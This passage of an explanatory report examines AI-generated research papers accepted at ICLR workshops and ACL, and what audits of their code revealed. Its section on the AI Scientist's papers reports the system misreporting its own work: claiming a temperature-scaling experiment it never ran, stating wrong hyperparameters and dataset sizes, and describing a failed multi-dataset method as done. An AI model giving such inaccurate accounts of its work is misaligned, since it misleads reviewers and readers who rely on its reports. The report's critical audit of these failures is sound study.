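# AI-generated research papers that passed peer review, and what experts found when they checked them

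## How AI systems write papers and what peer review checks

An AI scientist system is software built on large language models that takes research from an idea through experiments to a written paper, with little or no human help. Before large language models existed, a laboratory system called the Robot Scientist was already working out the functions of yeast genes in 2009. The newer systems also write the paper, and they mostly do research in machine learning, where experiments need only a computer. The AI Scientist, made by the Tokyo company Sakana AI, is one of the most prominent. Version 1 (2024) starts from code that a human wrote, while version 2 (2025) can write its own.

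Some AI-generated papers have passed peer review, in which other researchers in the field read a paper and advise on whether to publish it. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) lists acceptances at workshops of the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and at the 2025 main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, for papers with varying amounts of human involvement. An acceptance is evidence about the paper the reviewers read. Whether it is also evidence about the underlying research depends on how much of that research the paper reports and how many of the faults visible in the paper the reviewers catch.

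### From a prompt to a finished paper

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes both versions of The AI Scientist stage by stage. Version 2 splits the work among several commercial models from 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's o3 proposes ideas and criticises code, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 writes the code, and OpenAI's GPT-4o inspects the plots.

A run begins with a prompt that names a subfield or theme. The language model then generates many research ideas. In version 2, each idea resembles a paper's abstract, with a problem, a method and an expected outcome. In version 1, the model also grades its own ideas from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility. The software searches Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, and drops ideas that are too similar to existing work. Version 1 allows up to ten rounds of queries. The finished paper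 presents one idea and does not show how many others the model proposed, which queries the software ran or which near matches it found, so a reader who doubts that the idea is new has to repeat the search. The reader also cannot tell whether the hypothesis in the introduction is the one the run started with.

To write the code, Version 1 modifies the human-written starting program. It then works through a plan of up to five experiments in order, with up to four repair attempts when one crashes. Version 2 uses a tree search instead. Each node is one attempt at an experiment and contains a plan, a Python script, the results and the plots. If the script crashes, the software labels the node buggy and may try to fix it in a new node that branches off from it. If the script finishes, a vision-language model (a model that reads images as well as text) checks the plots for problems such as missing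 legends and nonsensical axes. A node counts as non-buggy if its script finishes and its plots pass this check.

That shows little about whether the code is correct, because a script can run to the end and produce tidy plots while implementing something other than the method in the plan. The software stores o3's critique of the code with each node, which might catch the mismatch, but the paper includes neither the critique nor the failed attempts.

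Version 2 runs its experiments in four stages. It first gets a basic prototype working, then tunes the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which stay fixed while the network trains), then carries out the main research plan, and finally runs ablations, which remove or alter one component at a time to see what it contributes. Lu and colleagues give an example from a run on shortcut learning, in which neural networks tend to rely on an easy cue, such as the colour of a digit, when the task calls for its shape. In the first node, the software built a coloured version of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and tested whether slowing the learning of certain weights made the network less dependent on colour. In later nodes, it fixed a crash, added a dataset of celebrity faces and another of bird photographs, balanced the combinations of colour and digit in the training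 and test data, and replaced skewed data splits with stratified ones. Changing the test data alters what the final score means, though all of these changes may be good practice. Readers can take such a change into account only if the write-up includes it.

Throughout the search in version 2, GPT-4o chooses which node to build on by ranking the working nodes on their performance, how training progressed and the quality of the plots. At the end of each stage, a language model picks the most promising node as the root of the next stage. The paper need not mention the discarded branches, and for a statistical reason this is probably the most consequential omission.

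Machine learning researchers normally keep a test set, data put aside during development and used only to measure the final method. Suppose a search tries twenty variants of a method, all with a true accuracy of 70%, and scores each on 1,000 test examples. Each score has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points ($\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 1000}$). If the errors are independent, the best of the twenty scores will average about 72.7%. A paper that reports only the best score would therefore overstate the method's accuracy by almost three points. Luo and colleagues call this post-hoc selection bias and compare it to training on the test data. Choosing between experiments using a separate validation set, rather than test results, avoids this bias.

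Version 2 has one partial safeguard. It repeats an experiment with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements of training) and reports the mean and the spread. This exposes results that depended on a lucky seed, but not methods that happened to suit the particular test examples, because every repetition uses the same examples.

The language model writes the paper by filling in a blank conference template from its notes and figures. It runs up to 20 rounds of literature search and writes a short justification, which readers never see, for each citation. A vision-language model checks that captions match their figures, and the draft goes through several rounds of revision. A caption can match its figure even when both are based on a faulty run. This stage can also introduce hallucinated results, which are made-up numbers, experiments or citations. Readers can't tell a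 made-up number from a real one just by looking at it.

In the last stage, a program that Lu and colleagues call the Automated Reviewer reads the finished PDF and scores it, so even the system's own review doesn't check the record of the experiments. They found that its scores rose with the length of the search, up to 30 nodes per paper. A longer search can find a better experiment, but it also produces more candidates, which makes it more likely that one looks good by chance. The scores alone don't distinguish between these explanations.

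A run of version 2 typically takes from several hours to over 15 hours. People may also choose among the outputs, as Sakana's team did before submitting papers to a workshop, and the manuscript does not show that choice. Information left out of the paper, including omitted experiments, may still be in the trace log, which records everything the system did. The people who ran the system decide whether anyone outside the team can read the log.

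### How a conference reviews a paper

Machine learning researchers publish their most prestigious work at conferences. Review procedures differ a little between conferences. The 2021 meeting of Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest, is unusually well documented because its programme chairs studied it. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the meeting received 9,122 submissions and had more than 8,000 unpaid reviewers and 708 unpaid area chairs.

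Review was double-blind, so authors removed anything that could identify them and did not learn who their reviewers were. Nearly every paper got at least three reviews. Each reviewer assessed the paper's originality, quality, clarity and significance in writing and rated it overall from 1 to 10, where 6 meant marginally above the acceptance threshold and 5 marginally below. The authors then had a week to reply, and a discussion followed. An area chair, a more senior researcher responsible for a batch of papers, weighed all of this in a meta-review and recommended a decision. Senior area chairs compared standards across batches and helped settle borderline cases. In the end, 25.6% of submissions were accepted.

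Reviewers also rated their own confidence from 1 to 5. Only the top grade included a statement that the reviewer had carefully checked the mathematics and other details. A reviewer who chose 3, "fairly confident", was also stating that they had not. The form had no field about running the code. Authors themselves reported, on a checklist of good practice, whether they had supplied code and data. Luo and colleagues similarly write that journals and conferences generally evaluate mainly the final paper, and occasionally the code that comes with it.

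Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference, each with its own theme and organisers. Their papers are usually preliminary and are accepted more easily. Sakana AI submitted to the workshop *I Can't Believe It's Not Better*, which collects cases where deep learning disappoints, including negative results. According to Lu and colleagues, the workshop accepted 70% of its papers in 2025, while the main ICLR conference accepted 32%. These rates are an inexact measure of the difference in standards, because researchers send different work to workshops than to main conferences. Still, acceptance at the workshop gives less reason for confidence in a paper than acceptance at the main conference, and a reader who sees only "accepted at ICLR" cannot tell which one accepted it.

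### How reliable human reviewers are

The error rate of peer review on human-written papers was already an open question before AI-written papers began to pass it. NeurIPS has twice measured how consistently its committees decide. In 2014 the programme chairs gave about 170 of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of them. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits this experiment.

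Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2021 on a larger scale. They picked 10% of submissions at random, copied each one, and gave the two copies to different reviewers, area chairs and senior area chairs. The committees did not know about the second copy, but the authors did and were told to answer each set of reviews independently. After early withdrawals and rejections on formal grounds, 882 papers remained.

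Both committees accepted 99 of them. On another 203, or 23.0%, one committee recommended acceptance and the other did not. If two committees each accepted a share $p$ of papers by lottery, they would disagree on a share $2p(1-p)$, which is 35.1% at the actual acceptance rate of 22.7%. The real committees therefore disagreed less often than a lottery would predict, but their disagreement rate was closer to the lottery's than to zero. The 23% slightly understates disagreement because it counts as agreements the 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews. Without those papers, the share rises to 26.6%.

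Disagreement was higher among the accepted papers. Each committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted, compared with 77.3% if acceptance had been random. About half of the accepted papers would therefore change if the conference were rerun with new reviewers. The 2014 figures were nearly the same, so decisions had not become noticeably more arbitrary even though the conference had grown more than fivefold. Accepting fewer papers would not have made the decisions more consistent. If NeurIPS had accepted only the papers that a committee chose for a talk or a spotlight, one committee would have accepted 29 of the duplicated papers and the other 25, with 3 in common.

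Much of the disagreement is harmless because it concerns borderline papers. Area chairs could mark a decision as one that might move up or down, and counting these near misses as agreement lowers the inconsistent share to 16.0%. When Beygelzimer and colleagues showed chairs the other committee's discussion, they received answers for 99 of the 203 papers. Of these answers, 48% described a borderline paper with no real disagreement, and only 7% conceded that the other committee was right. Some authors focused on answering reviews of only the copy with the better scores, which may have increased the disagreement between committees.

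A smaller part of the disagreement arose because one committee found a serious problem that the other missed, such as close prior work, an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method. Four papers that one committee had accepted were ultimately rejected for what the chairs considered a fatal flaw. Ordinary submissions go to only one committee, so they don't get this second check.

Agreement is a limited measure of review quality, since two committees can agree on a paper and both miss that its main result is wrong. To measure how many errors reviewers find, medical journals have deliberately added errors to papers, so that they know what there is to find. In *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, Godlee et al. (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on two of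 the eight on average. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed this number. One group received the paper as a routine request, without knowing it was part of a study. The researchers found no significant differences between the groups, which is evidence against the suspicion that reviewers are less careful when they know the exercise is artificial.

A larger trial followed at the *BMJ*, the British medical journal. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues took three published reports of randomised trials, removed the authors' names and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. About 600 reviewers took part, and some received training after the first paper. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), a later analysis by Schroter, Black and colleagues, reports that reviewers found on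 average 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They most often noticed biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients or clinics to treatment.

Training helped reviewers somewhat, but only briefly. The two trained groups found about three major errors in the second paper, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. Six months after the training, the advantage was no longer significant. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, has since pooled ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve the detection of errors. Reviewers also have little time to look for errors; those in the *BMJ* trial spent just under two hours on a paper, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review of such experiments.

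Reviewers who find few of a paper's errors may still reject it, because one serious flaw is enough. Among untrained reviewers, 76% recommended rejecting the second manuscript, and Schroter and colleagues point out that some may have stopped looking once they had found enough to reject it. Journals also ask more than one person to review a paper. If three reviewers each had an independent 29% chance of noticing any given error, together they would notice about 64% of the errors. In practice the figure will be lower, because some errors are easier to spot than others and reviewers tend to notice the same ones.

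These trials concern medicine, so their percentages can't be applied directly to machine learning. A more important difference is that every planted error was in the manuscript, where an attentive reader could have found it. A discarded experiment or a mistake in an AI scientist system's code may not appear in the manuscript, and a reviewer could then suspect it only if a result looked implausible. For such flaws, the trials' finding that a reviewer catches two or three of eight or nine errors is best read as a generous upper estimate.

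### What an auditor can see

An audit, as distinct from a review, checks a finished paper against its code, its data, its logs or the literature. Auditors of AI-written papers have had very different amounts of this material, so their findings are hard to compare without knowing how much each auditor had.

| Access | What the auditor can check | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Paper only | Consistency, plausibility, citations, closeness to earlier work | Whatever the text omits or misstates about the experiments |
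| Paper and code | Whether the code implements the stated method and measure; data leakage, where information from the test set reaches training or tuning | Discarded experiments; whether this code produced the reported numbers |
| Full trace logs | How many experiments ran, on which data, and how the software chose among them; whether a reported number occurs in the record | Gaps in the log; results that depended on chance |
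| Rerun of the experiments | Whether the code yields the reported numbers and how far they vary | Selection on the test set, unless the auditor brings fresh data |
| Questions to the authors | Choices and reasons that no document contains | Whatever the authors do not know or do not disclose |

The first three levels build on one another. Any of them can also include a rerun or an exchange with the authors, although a rerun without the original code requires rebuilding the method from its description. In ordinary conference review, reviewers read the paper, put questions to the authors, and sometimes look at the code.

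A flaw counts no matter how much access the auditor had, but finding none rules out only the kinds of flaws that access could have revealed. For example, an expert who closely reads only the paper and finds nothing wrong has ruled out contradictions and implausible claims, but has learned almost nothing about how many experiments the system discarded.

Rerunning a paper's code is the most stringent check for hallucinated results. If the code gives 64% where the paper reports 71%, something is wrong. But a rerun is a weak check for post-hoc selection bias. If a system tries twenty variants and reports the one that scored best by luck, that variant will score best again on the same test examples, and the rerun will seem to confirm the result. Detecting the bias requires new test data or a log that shows the other nineteen variants.

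Questioning the authors is also less informative when software did the work. A human researcher can usually explain why an experiment is missing, but the people who operate an AI scientist system may never have read the code closely. If they ask a language model afterwards, it will produce a reason whether or not it was used in the run. The auditor cannot tell that explanation from a guess without a log to check it against.

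## The AI Scientist's workshop paper: its acceptance and its makers' own review

In early 2025 Sakana AI submitted three papers written by version 2 of The AI Scientist to the workshop *I Can't Believe It's Not Better*. One scored high enough to be accepted. Sakana's researchers and their university colleagues checked all three papers alongside the code and published their findings with seven of the workshop's reviews. Readers can therefore compare what the reviewers noticed with what the code did.

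### How the papers reached the workshop

The leaders of ICLR and the workshop's organisers agreed to the experiment in advance, and an ethics board at the University of British Columbia approved it. Sakana AI's blog post *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) explains that the company decided to submit three papers after talking to the organisers, to avoid overburdening the reviewers. The workshop had 43 submissions. Its reviewers knew that some might be AI-generated, but not which ones, and they could opt out of reviewing such papers. All sides agreed that Sakana would withdraw its papers after the reviews, whatever the scores, because researchers had not yet decided whether AI-generated papers belong in the same venues as human ones.

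The only human contributions the post mentions are supplying the broad topic and picking which three papers to submit. *The AI Scientist-v2*, the technical report on the system by Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), gives more detail. The team prompted the system with the workshop's theme, taken from its website, and got about twenty ideas, all in core machine learning. The team then asked for applications in fields such as agriculture, finance and public health, and got about twenty more. Team members chose three of these ideas, ran the whole system several times on each with different random seeds, read the finished manuscripts and submitted the best one for each idea.

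Lu and colleagues say they chose manuscripts that fit the workshop's topic well, were correctly formatted, and had code that ran without errors and correctly implemented the idea. People had therefore looked at the code before any reviewer saw the papers. Nobody edited the code, figures or text of the chosen manuscripts. For one idea, on detecting crop pests, the system struggled to fetch real-world data by itself, so the researchers downloaded a collection of images by hand. They also cut the collection to a tenth of its size to speed up the experiments.

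Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the experiment code for these papers. o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 came out after the workshop had reviewed the papers, so the flaws described below are those of a system running on models from 2024.

### The scores and the missing meta-review

Three reviewers gave one of the papers 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, an average of 6.33, which put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The other two papers fell short. Sakana AI then withdrew all three as planned, and the organisers, who knew about the experiment, did not carry out a meta-review. The company acknowledges that the organisers could in theory still have rejected the highest-scoring paper. When it writes that this paper passed peer review, it means the average score was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold.

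According to Lu and colleagues, the organisers later said they would very probably have accepted the paper. This is consistent with its rank of around nineteenth out of 43 submissions, since the workshop's 70% acceptance rate would admit about 30. Sakana also calls it the first fully AI-generated paper to pass the same review as human work. The word "fully" is essential to that claim because the systems Carl and Zochi had papers accepted at about the same time, with more human help.

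Two of the three reviewers allowed the team to publish their reviews. One gave the paper a 7 and was confident in the assessment. The other gave it a 6 and rated their confidence 2 out of 5, which on this workshop's form meant they had quite likely not understood central parts of the paper.

### What the accepted paper reported

The accepted paper, *Compositional Regularization: Unexpected Obstacles in Enhancing Neural Network Generalization*, is about the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. A child who has learned to add and multiply can work out 3 × 4 without having seen that problem before. Neural networks are often bad at this. The AI Scientist proposed to improve them with regularisation, which adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises, to steer the network towards some solutions over others.

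The network in question was an LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read, the hidden state. According to the paper, the penalty was the average squared change in the hidden state between one step and the next:

$$L_{\text{comp}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\lVert h_{t+1}-h_t\rVert^2$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state at step $t$ and $T$ is the length of the sequence. Training minimised $L_{\text{main}} + \lambda L_{\text{comp}}$, where $L_{\text{main}}$ measures the error in the answers and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Small steps were meant to encourage the network to build up an expression additively, which the paper describes as a simple form of compositionality.

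For the experiments, the system generated 1,000 random arithmetic expressions such as 3+4 for training and another 200 for testing, which the paper describes as "not seen during training". Without the penalty, the network answered about 84% of the test expressions correctly. A heavier penalty reduced the changes it was meant to, but accuracy did not improve and sometimes fell. Accuracy also dropped as the expressions became more complex, with or without the penalty. The paper concludes that regularisation of this kind may not be enough to produce compositional generalisation. The system had originally proposed using two standard benchmarks, tests on machine translation and a comparison with rival methods, but none of these appear in the paper.

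The reviewers liked the clear account of a negative result. They asked for a better explanation of why the penalty should help, and for experiments on other kinds of network and on tasks beyond arithmetic. These are sensible requests that a reader can make from the text alone. In their summary of all three reviews, Yamada and colleagues mention no doubts about the data or whether the code matched the description.

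### What the team found in the code

The most serious problem was data leakage. Each expression in the dataset combined two numbers from 1 to 9 using addition or multiplication, so only $9 \times 9 \times 2 = 162$ expressions were possible. The training set contained 1,000 random draws from them. The team checked by generating the data ten times and found that, on average, about 57% of the test set also appeared in the training set.

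The true overlap was probably much higher than 57%. If the draws are independent, the chance that a given expression is missing from the training set is $(161/162)^{1000}$, or about 0.2%, so nearly every test expression should also be a training expression. The team seems to have counted each repeated expression once but divided by the full size of the test set. Two hundred draws from 162 expressions contain about 115 distinct ones, and 115 divided by 200 is about 57%. Using all four operators would lower the overlap only to about 95%.

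Leakage usually makes a method look better than it is, but here it undermines a negative result. The aim was to test whether the penalty helps a network with combinations that were not in its training data, and the test set had almost no such combinations. The experiment mostly measured how well the network had learned the expressions it had trained on, so it can't show whether the penalty helps with new ones.

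The code also applied the penalty to the embeddings, the vectors that represent individual symbols before the LSTM processes them, although the paper describes applying it to the LSTM's hidden states. Yamada and colleagues treat this mainly as unclear writing and recommend different notation, but it seems more important than that. The embedding of "3" is the same wherever the symbol occurs, so the penalty pulls the vectors for digits and operators towards one another, although the network has to tell them apart to get the answer right. This differs from smoothing the hidden states and has less to do with the paper's stated reasoning. The reviewer who gave a 7 praised the idea of "squeezing" the hidden representations, which the system had not tested.

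Some errors were visible in the manuscript. An appendix compares the basic network with one that has an attention mechanism, which lets the network weigh different parts of the input. According to the text, the two performed about equally well, but the figure beside it shows the attention version far ahead, at 100% accuracy. The team reran the experiment and again got 100% for the attention version, against 85% for the basic network. When they used the numbers 10 to 19 instead of 1 to 9, accuracy fell to 56% and 0% respectively, and they concluded that the original task had been too easy. The harder version doesn't settle whether either network can generalise, because with the same two operators it has only 200 possible expressions and would have had the same leakage.

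The paper also misreported its settings. It listed penalty weights of 0.3 and 0.7 where the code used 0.01, a dropout rate (the share of units that training switches off at random) of 0.2 where the code used 0.3, and a component that was not in the code. Someone repeating the work from the text would therefore have run a somewhat different experiment. Sakana AI also calls it embarrassing that the paper credited the LSTM to a 2016 textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues instead of to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who introduced it in 1997. Any specialist could catch this mistake, but correcting it would not change the results.

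Despite all this, Yamada and colleagues considered the paper technically sound. They gave it 5 out of 10 as a workshop paper, a borderline accept, and 4 out of 10 as a main-conference paper, a borderline reject. The workshop score is hard to reconcile with the test-set overlap they found, which they say could significantly affect the reliability of the results. The main text of the 2026 *Nature* article by Lu and colleagues does not mention the overlap and refers readers to its supplement for analysis of the individual papers.

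Sakana AI defends the choice of workshop on the grounds that the workshop had a broad scope and that science suffers when negative results go unpublished. Both points are fair, but a wrongly implemented method tends to show no improvement, just like a method that doesn't work. Reviewers at a workshop on disappointing results expect disappointing scores, so they have less reason to look for a bug than they would if a score were surprisingly good. They therefore need the code more than most reviewers do, but the ones here appear to have judged the paper from its text.

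### The two rejected papers

One of the rejected papers studied how wrong labels in the training data affect calibration, which is how well a network's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The paper reported that temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence, brought only limited improvement. The system never ran that experiment. Yamada and colleagues found that the code defined temperature scaling but never used it. They think the model writing the paper inferred from the plan and the unused code that the experiment had been done. The prompt for the writing stage included an instruction not to invent results missing from the logs.

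One reviewer came close to discovering this. The reviewer noted that the paper claims to use temperature scaling but does not make its effect clear, but couldn't tell from the manuscript whether the experiment was badly reported or had never happened. The paper was easy to reject on other grounds because it had question marks in place of citations, unreadable figures and, in the same reviewer's opinion, the look of a late draft. A better-formatted version with the same hallucinated result might have got further.

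The paper also stated that training lasted 100 epochs (passes through the data), but the code used 20 or 30. It reported a calibration error of up to 0.35, but its own figure showed 0.23 or 0.24. It claimed consistent results on an additional dataset of house numbers without providing a figure or any other evidence.

The other rejected paper, on crop pests, claimed to study training on several datasets at once. But the system had trained a separate model on each dataset, including satellite and medical images with no obvious connection to pests. According to the code review, the AI Scientist had written a version that trained one model on all the data, but it failed to run, and the search continued with simpler code that ran without errors. The write-up kept the language of the original plan. One would expect this weakness in a search that rejects scripts mainly for crashing or producing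 bad plots.

The pest paper also stated that its dataset had 25,126 images, but the experiments used around 2,500. In this case, the people running the system had reduced the dataset, and the manuscript reported its original size.

| Paper | Published scores from workshop reviewers | Team's score as a workshop paper | Team's score as a conference paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularisation | 6, 7, 6 | 5 | 4 |
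| Label noise and calibration | 3, 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Pest detection | 3, 7, 4 | 3 | 2 |

One reviewer gave the pest paper a 7 out of 10, equal to the accepted paper's highest score, and answered yes to a question about scientific rigour because the authors had conducted several experiments. Two other reviewers saw that the conclusions did not follow. With different reviewers, the pest paper might have had a chance of acceptance.

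In the *Nature* article, Lu and colleagues list the system's common failures: naive or underdeveloped ideas, wrong implementations of the main idea, a lack of methodological rigour, errors in running experiments, duplicate figures, and hallucinations such as inaccurate citations. The three workshop papers contain examples of nearly all of these. The list doesn't separate failures that readers can see in a paper from those they can find only by checking the code. Duplicate figures and bad citations are visible, and better formatting checks should eliminate them fairly quickly. If wrong implementations and unperformed experiments became rarer more slowly, later papers would look more trustworthy than they were.

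### How many of the papers were good enough

In all its accounts, the team judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference, but its judgements differ on the workshop. In the 2025 blog post, Sakana AI wrote that the papers it had submitted "may qualify for the ICLR workshop track". In the technical report of April 2025, the team rated two of them 3 out of 10 as workshop papers, a clear rejection, and found only the third good enough. Lu and colleagues repeated that verdict in *Nature* in 2026.

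There is a smaller disagreement about how far the papers fell short of the main conference's standard. The Vector Institute, a Canadian research institute that took part in the project, writes in its own account, *The AI Scientist*, that none of them came close. Yet the team had scored the accepted paper a borderline reject at conference level, which would put it quite near. Given the leakage, the institute's description seems more accurate.

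The team and the workshop's reviewers preferred the same paper, but this agreement is weak evidence that either judgement was reliable. It isn't clear whether the team settled its scores before it saw the reviewers', and both groups could easily tell a tidy manuscript from two with missing references.

### What one acceptance out of three can show

If a human group submitted three typical papers to the workshop, each with an independent 70% chance of acceptance, the probability of at least one acceptance would be $1 - 0.3^3$, or 97%, and the group would average 2.1 acceptances. One acceptance in three is below that average, although with so few papers the difference could be chance. Given one success in three tries, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying acceptance rate runs from about 1% to 91%.

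Even that wide range applies only to papers that people had already selected. Judging the system's average output would require knowing how many manuscripts the team discarded and how good they were. Yamada and colleagues write only that they ran each idea multiple times. Suppose, for illustration, that they ran each of the three ideas ten times and that any single manuscript had a 5% chance of being good enough for the workshop. If they could always recognise a good manuscript, they would have had a 79% chance of finding at least one to submit ($1 - 0.95^{30}$), even though the system failed 95% of the time.

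Lu and colleagues respond that the selected papers would have existed in exactly the same form without any filtering, but alongside other papers and at a greater total cost. Yamada and colleagues compare the procedure to a professor deciding which of many students' projects are ready to submit. They add that they wanted to find out whether the system could produce at least one paper that survives review, not how often it does so.

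This is a convincing reply to the charge that humans really wrote the paper. Choosing a manuscript does not change its text, and the experiment shows that a system running on 2024 models could produce a paper that three reviewers would recommend for a workshop. The reply is weaker for the pest paper, for which people supplied and shrank the data. It also treats the resources required as a side issue, although a large part of them is the time of experts who read manuscripts and check code, which peer review is short of. If the team had submitted everything, as Yamada and colleagues say they could have done in principle, the workshop's reviewers would have had to do the filtering without the team's code check.

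*Nature* published an editorial alongside its article on the AI Scientist, and the Gambian newspaper The Point reprinted it the following week as a guest editorial. In the reprint, *AI scientists are changing research* (2026), *Nature*'s editors call the workshop paper's finding "unusually underwhelming" and explain that they published the article because of how the work was done. They report that peer review led the researchers to say more about the system's weaknesses and about ethics, and to tone down their statements about automating the entire research process, because humans had helped to filter the most promising outputs.

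The published article states the filtering in its main text, next to the account of the workshop, but its abstract describes "a pipeline for automating the entire scientific process end to end". That claim has been repeated more widely than the disclosure about filtering. Sakana AI's post announcing the *Nature* article describes submitting "unedited, fully AI-generated papers" and doesn't mention the filtering. Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* describes the paper as written "without human involvement".

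## Carl and Zochi: accepted papers with more human help

In 2025, ICLR workshops also accepted papers by two other AI scientist systems, Carl and Zochi. Carl comes from Autoscience Institute, a start-up in San Mateo, and Zochi comes from the company Intology. Zochi later had a paper accepted at the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which is much more selective than a workshop. Most of the evidence about how people and software divided the work comes from the two companies, so the human share is harder to establish than for The AI Scientist.

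### Carl's papers

Autoscience announced Carl's first acceptances on 3 March 2025. According to AI News' *Autoscience Carl the first AI scientist writing peer reviewed papers* (2025), they were in ICLR's Tiny Papers track. Carl reads published research, proposes hypotheses, writes code to test them and writes up the results. Autoscience's staff told it whether to continue at certain stages, to avoid wasting computing time. They also corrected and formatted the citations, and sometimes copied text by hand from newer OpenAI models that the software could not call directly. For Carl's first paper, they helped write the related-work section and refined the language. Later versions of Carl reportedly did not need this help.

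The stop signals can make the finished papers better than the system's average work even if, as AI News describes them, they have no influence on the specifics of the research. Suppose one run in ten would produce a sound paper, and a person at a checkpoint stops 80% of the unsound runs and none of the sound ones. Out of 100 runs, 10 sound and 18 unsound ones would continue, so about 36% of the finished papers would be sound instead of 10%. Help with the related-work section also matters, because reviewers learn from that section which earlier research to compare the paper with.

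Three of Carl's four submissions were accepted. The reviewers did not know that an AI system had written the papers, according to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026).

Sakana AI disputes how much these acceptances mean. In a footnote to its announcement, it describes a group with partially AI-generated papers in the Tiny Papers track. The footnote doesn't name Autoscience, but the track and the tasks done by humans match. Sakana argues that the track had lower requirements than most workshop tracks and aimed to be inclusive, and points out that reviewers on average recommended rejecting the papers. Sakana is a competitor, but it cites the group's own technical report for the scores, and the group also published reviews of two papers.

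Buntz (2025), in *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically*, reports Autoscience's own comparison with Sakana. Autoscience points out that Carl had a higher acceptance rate (three of four, against one of three for Sakana) and that Carl's papers went through a meta-review, while Sakana's did not. It adds that Carl's papers were accepted at standard workshops, whereas Sakana chose a niche workshop on negative results. The two companies' descriptions of the venue are compatible, since a standard workshop can contain a more lenient track for short papers.

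Seven papers are too few to rank the systems by acceptance rate. If the four acceptances had been assigned to the seven papers at random, Carl would have received at least three 37% of the time. Autoscience has a better argument in the meta-review, because organisers decided to accept Carl's papers. But if Sakana's account of the scores is right, they did so against the reviewers' average recommendation. Reviewers supported Sakana's paper, but it received no formal decision.

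In April 2025 Autoscience reported that a workshop had accepted another paper by Carl. This one was full-length, so the objection about short papers does not apply. The company said people had edited only the citations and formatting. For the paper, *Investigating Alignment Signals in Initial Token Representations*, Carl trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal representations, to predict from the first stages of processing whether the model would refuse a request. Carl reported 93.1% accuracy. How impressive that is depends on the share of requests the model refused. If it refused 90% of them, a classifier that always predicted a refusal would score 90%.

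### Zochi's workshop papers

One of Zochi's two workshop papers proposes a way to adapt a language model to several tasks at once. Training a model to do one task better can make it worse at another. The method, called CS-ReFT, learns a separate set of changes to the model's hidden states for each skill, and a small component called a router combines them. The preprint, *Compositional Subspace Representation Fine-tuning for Adaptive Large Language Models* (Zhou, 2025), carries the label "Zochi Generated Preprint" at the top and lists one human author, Andy Zhou of Intology. The record of the workshop version, under the same title, lists two human authors, Zhou and Arel (2025).

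According to the abstract, the method gave Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, a win rate of 93.94% on the AlpacaEval benchmark, compared with 86.30% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The win rate is the share of prompts on which another language model rates the tested model's answer above a reference answer. Llama-2-7B did better against the reference answers, but this doesn't show that it would beat GPT-3.5 Turbo directly. An overall win rate also doesn't show whether training on one skill still harmed another, the problem the method was meant to solve, because that would require comparing performance on each skill separately.

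According to a forum thread, *AI-authored papers*, which is a second-hand source, the reviewers scored the paper 7, 6 and 7, and AI wrote all of it within a week. The other workshop paper, *Siege*, was about attacks that get language models to ignore their safety rules. Intology developed it into the ACL submission.

### Zochi's ACL paper

The 2025 ACL meeting was a much harder test. It received more than 8,300 submissions and accepted 1,700 for the main conference, about 20%, according to the welcome message in the ACL (2025) proceedings. Another 1,392 went into Findings, a companion publication. Zochi's paper, *Tempest*, was accepted to the main conference. Intology's *Zochi Achieves Main Conference Acceptance at ACL 2025* gives the paper's final meta-review score as 4, which the company says put it in the top 8.2% of submissions.

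If that figure is right, the paper was not a borderline acceptance. But exact rankings near the top may be unreliable, since the duplicate committees at NeurIPS 2021 agreed on very few of the papers they picked for talks and spotlights.

Intology writes that people gave Zochi only a general research area, new ways of attacking language models. The system then chose a direction, developed and programmed a method, ran the experiments and wrote the text. People made the figures, corrected minor formatting and writing errors, and verified the results and code before submission. They also wrote the reply to the reviewers without using Zochi.

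The reply makes it hard to accept Intology's claim that Zochi passed peer review "independently". An area chair considers the reply when deciding, and Intology gives only the final score, so readers cannot tell how much the reply helped. A workshop had also reviewed the earlier version of the work. Intology credits Zochi with improving the design and adding experiments afterwards, but does not say whether anyone gave Zochi the workshop's reviews. If someone did, Zochi had more to work from than a general research area.

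Intology also says it submitted a single paper because it considered this contribution valuable enough for peer review. It does not disclose how many other papers Zochi had produced, so readers cannot calculate a success rate.

### Who was first, and at what

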